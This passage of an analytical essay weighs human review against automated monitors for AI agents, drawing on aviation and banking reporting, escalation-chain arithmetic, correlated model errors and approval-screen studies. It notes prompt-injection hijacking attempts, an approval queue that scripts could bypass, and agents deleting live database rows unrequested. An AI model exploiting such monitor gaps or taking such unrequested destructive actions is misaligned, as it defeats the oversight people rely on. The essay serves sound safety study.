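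The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to close this gap. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

Pilots who report a violation within 10 days also avoid a fine or licence suspension for it, even if the FAA finds that they broke a rule. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. These limits make the promise easier to defend, because it doesn't protect someone who is reckless or repeatedly breaks the rules.

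Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who may phone the reporter to clear up details. They then remove everything that could identify the person and destroy the original. NASA can't fix a hazard itself, so it sends an alert to an organisation that can. After one alert about a confusing taxiway at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway.

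The system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA acknowledges that nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, since it may rise because more people trust the system.

#### Banks that rarely hear back

American banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law requires these reports, and a bank that misses too many may face a penalty like U.S. Bank's. This leads to many reports, but it gives banks more reason to file when in doubt than to make each report useful.

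Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal arm opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing under the bank secrecy law, usually a suspicious activity report. This national percentage shows that some reports are useful, but to adjust its monitor, a bank needs to know which of its own reports helped and which wasted an investigator's time. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't give banks this information.

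GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reports that representatives of financial firms wanted more updates on priority threats and more tips on writing reports. FinCEN publishes advisories and holds meetings where banks and investigators exchange information. These help banks decide what to look for, but banks don't learn from them whether a particular alert was worth raising.

FinCEN also surveys the officials who search its database, and 91% of those who answered in 2025 found the data valuable. Earlier surveys had response rates of only 2% to 10%, and FinCEN warns that low response may also limit the usefulness of the latest results. Officials who find the reports useless may not bother to answer. The government-wide data that the GAO has called for would be better evidence. The Justice Department had been working towards this but closed the unit responsible in 2025. The GAO's recommendation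 was still open in early 2026.

| | Aviation reports | Suspicious activity reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why people file | Protection from a penalty, and a wish to warn others | The law requires it |
| Who receives them | NASA, which can't punish anyone | FinCEN, which can fine the bank |
| What comes back | Follow-up calls, alerts and published lessons | Mostly general advice and statistics |
| Main weakness | NASA depends on others to act | Banks rarely learn which reports helped |

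#### Thousands of warnings near Washington

Aviation has also failed to use what people reported. Between 2021 and the collision near Reagan National, various systems recorded more than 15,200 incidents in which helicopters and airliners came too near each other around the airport, including 85 close calls. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026), the FAA largely reviewed the incidents one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. No combined review led to a change in the helicopter routes, one of which passed as little as 75 feet below landing aircraft.

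An NTSB specialist also told the hearing that air traffic staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. After a near-collision in 2013, a local group did recommend moving the helicopter traffic, but the FAA never moved it. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* also faults the FAA for not acting on concerns from local controllers and helicopter operators.

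People are more willing to report when they trust the recipient, when they won't lose their jobs over an honest mistake, and when earlier reports have led to changes. The reports become useful when someone who knows the work can ask follow-up questions, someone looks for patterns across the reports, and someone with authority has to respond.

An AI company could apply this to its own reviewers. A reviewer might realise in the afternoon that they approved a harmful command that morning, and that no monitor has flagged it. If admitting the mistake only lowers their accuracy score, they may keep quiet. The company could exempt unintentional mistakes from discipline if the reviewer reports them within a day, and send the reports to a team outside the reviewer's management. That team should be able to require changes to the controls, and should tell the reviewer what changed.

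## Whether the human step adds safety

Every stage of escalation lets some harmful actions through, so a company can have a good monitor and decent reviewers and still stop fewer than half of them. This invented example follows 1,000 harmful actions through the chain:

| Stage | Success rate | Lost here | Still in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A monitor sees the action | 95% | 50 | 950 |
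| The monitor flags it | 90% | 95 | 855 |
| The case reaches a reviewer in time | 80% | 171 | 684 |
| The reviewer judges it correctly | 70% | 205 | 479 |
| The intervention works | 90% | 48 | 431 |

The chain stops about 43% of harmful actions (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90). If the software holds every flagged action until a reviewer answers, no case arrives too late, and the share rises to about 54%.

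Improving the weakest stage helps most. Perfect judgement would raise the 43% to 62%, while perfect coverage would raise it only to 45%.

### What would happen without the reviewer

Whether the reviewer adds safety depends on what the software would otherwise do with a flagged action. The next table uses the same rates. It assumes that automatic blocks always work and that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the harmless actions they judge.

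| What happens to a flagged action | Harmful actions stopped | Flagged harmless actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It runs, and the software logs the flag | 0% | 0% |
| A reviewer judges it, and it runs if nobody answers in time | 43% | 4% |
| The software holds it until a reviewer answers | 54% | 5% |
| A reviewer judges it, and the software cancels it if nobody answers in time | 60% | 24% |
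| The software blocks it | 86% | 100% |

Human reviewers prevent a lot of harm compared with a log that nobody reads. But if the alternative is an automatic block, a reviewer can only release actions that would have been stopped, which makes the system more useful and less safe.

That changes if having reviewers lets the company run a more sensitive monitor. A company that blocks every flagged action can't tolerate many false alarms, so it might have to set a threshold that catches only 60% of harmful actions. Blocking would then stop 57% of harmful actions, about the same as holding flagged actions for a reviewer. If reviewers judged 80% of cases correctly, holding would stop 62%. Reviewers can also revoke an agent's access or fix the rule that caused the problem, which these figures don't include.

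### When the stages affect each other

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the right total only if each rate was measured on the cases that got through the earlier stages. A company that measures each stage separately can therefore get the total wrong.

Suppose half of all harmful actions are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor catches 100% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, and reviewers would correctly judge 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones. The averages are still 90% for the monitor and 70% for reviewers, which multiply to 63%. Together, these two stages actually catch about 66% of all harmful actions, but only 36% of the subtle ones.

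Improving one stage can also make others worse. If the company lowers the monitor's threshold, detection might rise from 90% to 97%, but the extra flags might cut timely routing from 80% to 70% and correct judgement from 70% to 60%. The chain would then stop 35% of harmful actions instead of 43%.

Averaging across days can also overstate the share of harmful actions the chain stops, because some days have bursts. Suppose the chain stops 50% of harmful actions on ordinary days and 10% on days with bursts, and one day in ten has a burst. The average across days is 46%, but if half of all harmful actions happen on days with bursts, the chain stops only 30% of them.

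A reviewer who sees a model's answer may repeat the model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans, then combined the answers of three people per question. On questions that a model got wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw three candidate answers from the model. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers didn't design this as a causal comparison, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

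### Testing the whole chain

The most direct test is to plant harmful actions at the start of the escalation chain and count how many it stops. Planting them in the reviewer's queue tests only the reviewer. If a company plants 100 and the chain stops 43, the chain's true success rate is probably between 33% and 53%, so small tests can reveal a broken stage but not a modest improvement.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists measures to track alongside planted errors: how long cases wait, approvals per hour, time spent per case, and how often reviewers escalate or override. If the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, it recommends slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. These figures are easy to collect, but only planted errors directly measure reviewers' accuracy.

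**Replayed near misses** use real cases, which are harder to recognise as tests. The paper suggests first judging each case with ample time and resources to establish the right answer, then measuring what reviewers catch under their normal load. If reviewers catch 90% with ample time and 70% under normal load, better staffing or fewer cases might recover up to 20 points. Catching the 10% they miss even with ample time requires better evidence or training.

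The paper also suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished workflow, why it happened, and where somebody could have intervened. This is useful when several agents share a task, because a reviewer may understand each step and still miss how the steps fit together.

**Drills** test whether a reviewer's decision changes anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends working in a contained environment and disabling each part that an approval gate depends on, one at a time. Testers then try a rejection, a changed command, a timeout, an expired approval and any alternative route to the same action. The author's approval queue failed this audit because scripts could bypass it when components were missing. Another of the author's gates stopped enforcing its rule when the computer lacked a required program. A test of reviewers' judgement would have missed both faults.

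**Comparison without a reviewer** is the only one of these tests that measures what the person adds. A company can run the same mixture of harmful and harmless actions through three copies of its system, one with a reviewer, one with automatic blocking and one with automatic approval. It should count both the harm prevented and the legitimate work lost in each copy. The replay tests described earlier likewise compared each repair with leaving the agent's action alone.

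### The argument for sending people fewer cases

The argument for automation is that human reviewers miss a lot, automated reviewers miss less, and human attention is scarce. If all three are true, companies should automate most decisions and save people for the cases where they help most.

#### Reviewers miss a lot

How much human reviewers miss varies widely. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands among routine prompts, while the unassisted groups in Shi and colleagues' study correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe agent plans.

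Whether human review adds safety also depends on what the approval screen shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file that it built from raw invoices. The file name and recipient both look fine, so a reviewer needs the file's history to see the problem.

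The researchers compared four screens. The last column below puts each screen's catch rate into the 43% chain in place of the 70%:

| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Whole chain stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 28% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 35% |
| Also the user's limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 42% |
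| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 47% |

Showing reviewers better evidence more than halved unsafe approvals. However, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and half of the requests were malicious, far more than a real reviewer would see. Reviews took twice as long with the best screen as with the short description, so a longer queue could offset some of the gain for a busy team.

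#### Automated reviewers miss less

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the commands that its testers mostly approved, which strongly supports this premise for that kind of command. In a separate test with one agent, the system behind Hossain and colleagues' screens blocked actions by itself and cut the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Another of Anthropic's results shows little about what the classifier adds. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the tested Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, and at that rate 720 attempts would be expected to produce fewer than one success.

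People's advantage over models can disappear on harder judgements. Across all of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. The researchers chose tasks that models found difficult, so these figures don't represent everyday monitoring.

#### Attention is scarce

The premise that the human step adds safety is the least doubtful of the three. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes an AI coach that had more than 350,000 conversations with people between therapy sessions. A clinician who spent five minutes reading each one would need about 15 working years to read them all. The team instead combined preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuing evaluation by clinicians, whose findings led to improvements in the tool.

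The argument also depends on people using the attention they save to judge the remaining cases better, a premise its supporters often leave unstated. In Yan's experiment, cutting prompts from 18 to 10 didn't help participants catch more overreach. A company that halves its flags and then halves its review team also won't improve its review of the remaining cases.

### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

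Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions flagged by its safety pipeline from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level.

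These sessions are valuable because they are real and have consequences, but several selection problems make it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from auto mode.

The largest limitation is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, and the rates would differ only because the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

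Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Auto-mode users may have given their agents longer tasks, with more chances to do harm.

Many users had standing rules that skip the approval prompts, so a person did not see every command in "manual approval" sessions, and some of the harm in those sessions may have happened without a prompt. The comparison is still useful for choosing between the two modes as people actually use them, but it is weaker evidence about human judgement.

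Finally, a model did the grading. If it shares blind spots with the auto-mode classifier, it will miss some of the harm the classifier let through, which makes auto mode look safer.

Anthropic could solve most of these problems by randomly assigning willing users to a mode, counting harm across all sessions, and hiding the mode from the graders. A weaker alternative is to study the August 2026 switch to auto mode as the default. Personal and team plans switched first while enterprise plans kept the old default, so Anthropic could compare how harm changed in the two groups.

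### The arguments for keeping people involved

#### Models may share blind spots

A second reviewer helps only when it catches something that the first one missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers both accept something false:

shared misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

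*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' mistakes. If the checkers have miss rates of 5% and 10% and their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of cases get past both. If the weaker checker misses every case the better one misses, 5% get past both, so adding the weaker checker to the better one catches nothing more.

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the mistakes of two models from different companies, and about 0.41 between those of people and a model. If each reviewer alone has a 5% miss rate, the formula gives a shared miss rate of 4.4% for two models and 3.2% for a model and a person, so adding a person reduces misses more than adding a second model.

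Other research also finds that models make similar mistakes:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.
- According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between models from the same developer.
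- In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers of scientific papers repeated each other's specific criticisms 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers.

Choosing a monitor from another company may not help much, and accuracy often matters more than variety. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models by reading their internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared misses rose slightly.

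Their study also offers a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. A company could ask two monitors whether an action is authorised, and separately whether it is unauthorised. A monitor that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. In the paper's illustration, two models both accept 10 false claims out of 100, and on 6 of those they also both accept the opposite. The check finds those 6 but misses the other 4, because the models are consistently wrong about them.

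Human errors aren't automatically independent of the model's, either. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that its classifier missed. Nobody has a reliable way to tell when to trust the person over the model. In Shi and colleagues' study, choosing correctly between the two every time would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the methods tested did slightly worse on average than using the better source alone.

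#### Values and authority

Some cases need a person even if the monitor never makes a mistake. In the invoice example, software can work out that the file contains raw data and that the user forbade sending it, but only the user, or someone the user answers to, can make an exception.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues more broadly that when AI systems do AI research, AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody has shown that the review is adequate. It also argues that AI systems shouldn't improve themselves without human approval. Better evidence about AI reviewers could eventually show that their review is adequate, but it wouldn't settle who should have the authority to approve a system that improves itself.

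Still, neither argument requires a person to approve every command. People can exercise authority by setting limits in advance and deciding the exceptions.

#### Somebody has to answer for the result

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an AI system can't be penalized or held accountable the way an employee can. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's records, the customer needs a person or company that can explain the decision and correct it.

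The person accountable for an action doesn't have to be the one who reviews it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that responsibility should match control. If someone is accountable for an action they can't stop, the company should either give them the power to stop it or make the person who has that power accountable. A manager who sets the approval threshold can answer for its results without seeing each case.

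Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many reasons, and that each role needs different support. A reviewer whose job is to catch errors needs time and evidence, while one who hears customers' complaints also needs the power to offer a remedy.

#### Unused skills decay

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies an old observation about automation to AI agents. The more reliably a machine does a job, the less practice people get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they have to take over. An engineer who hasn't migrated a database in two years may no longer notice that an agent is running the steps in the wrong order.

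The paper also describes a feedback loop that can arise when developers train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review less careful.

The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The paper relies on research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early work such as a study of brain activity while people wrote essays with AI. None of this measures how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents.

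The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise and follow. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The paper partly accepts another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argues that tools can't fix exhausting shifts or missing expertise.

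Skill loss is a weak argument for sending people more routine cases, because approving an agent's work provides little practice in doing it. The paper instead recommends regular exercises without AI, planted errors with a break or retraining for reviewers who miss them, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. It warns that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving a share of decisions for people. This slows work somewhat but gives the company an up-to-date measure of how well its staff can do the job without AI.

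### Ben Green's critique

A weak reviewer can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable, as Green (2021) argues about government algorithms, such as those that help decide who receives benefits. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises these policies as restricting decisions made solely by software, emphasising human discretion, or requiring meaningful human input.

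The argument runs as follows:

1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't perform the oversight that the policies describe.
3. The policies therefore create a false sense of security without fixing the algorithms.
4. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

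Advisers in Poland's job centres, for example, had little practical freedom to override the algorithm. Green has made a similar point about reviewers who decide whether to ban Gmail accounts, who have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

The size of the harm depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. Suppose a system would cause 100 wrongful decisions a year, and reviewers prevent 43 of them. If the agency would have used the system anyway, adding reviewers is a clear improvement. If it adopted the system only because the rule required human review, the rule has led to 57 wrongful decisions a year that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

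Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public reviewed and approved its justification through a democratic process. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although the process would be slow for a company that changes its agents every week.

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the worry that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems. They would judge oversight by whether it reduces risk, so a regulator could reject a reviewer who holds the post but has no effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives more practical tests for what it calls "fictional human oversight". It recommends that companies set a minimum time for reviewing safety-critical decisions, give reviewers the original evidence, protect their independence, and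 define in advance which failures will stop a release.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* replies that Green's conclusion doesn't apply equally everywhere. A code reviewer can read the exact change, run tests and delay the release, while an official deciding on benefits may have no comparable way to check an algorithm's prediction. This is a fair limit on the critique, but a reviewer who approves a one-line command without seeing what it runs is closer to the official's position.

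### Which cases need a person

The premises on both sides depend on the type of case:

| Type of case | What matters most | Sensible role for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine command in a coding session | Reviewers catch few dangerous commands, and classifiers catch many | Handle repeated blocks and set the rules |
| Action whose harm depends on earlier steps | Reviewers do much better with well-organised evidence | Judge it while the software holds it |
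| Irreversible and expensive change | One miss can outweigh years of saved time | Approve it in addition to an automatic check |
| Exception to a user's restriction | The question is about authority | The person who set the restriction decides |
| Decision about someone's benefits or job | Reviewers may lack time, evidence or freedom to disagree | Test the oversight before deployment, and hear appeals |

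For irreversible changes, requiring approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer is worth the delay, even when the human is the weaker checker. If the classifier misses 11% of harmful actions and a well-informed reviewer misses 24%, about 2.6% get past both when their mistakes are independent. In the worst case, the reviewer misses everything the classifier misses, and 11% still get through. The company should therefore test both on the same planted cases and count how many get past both.
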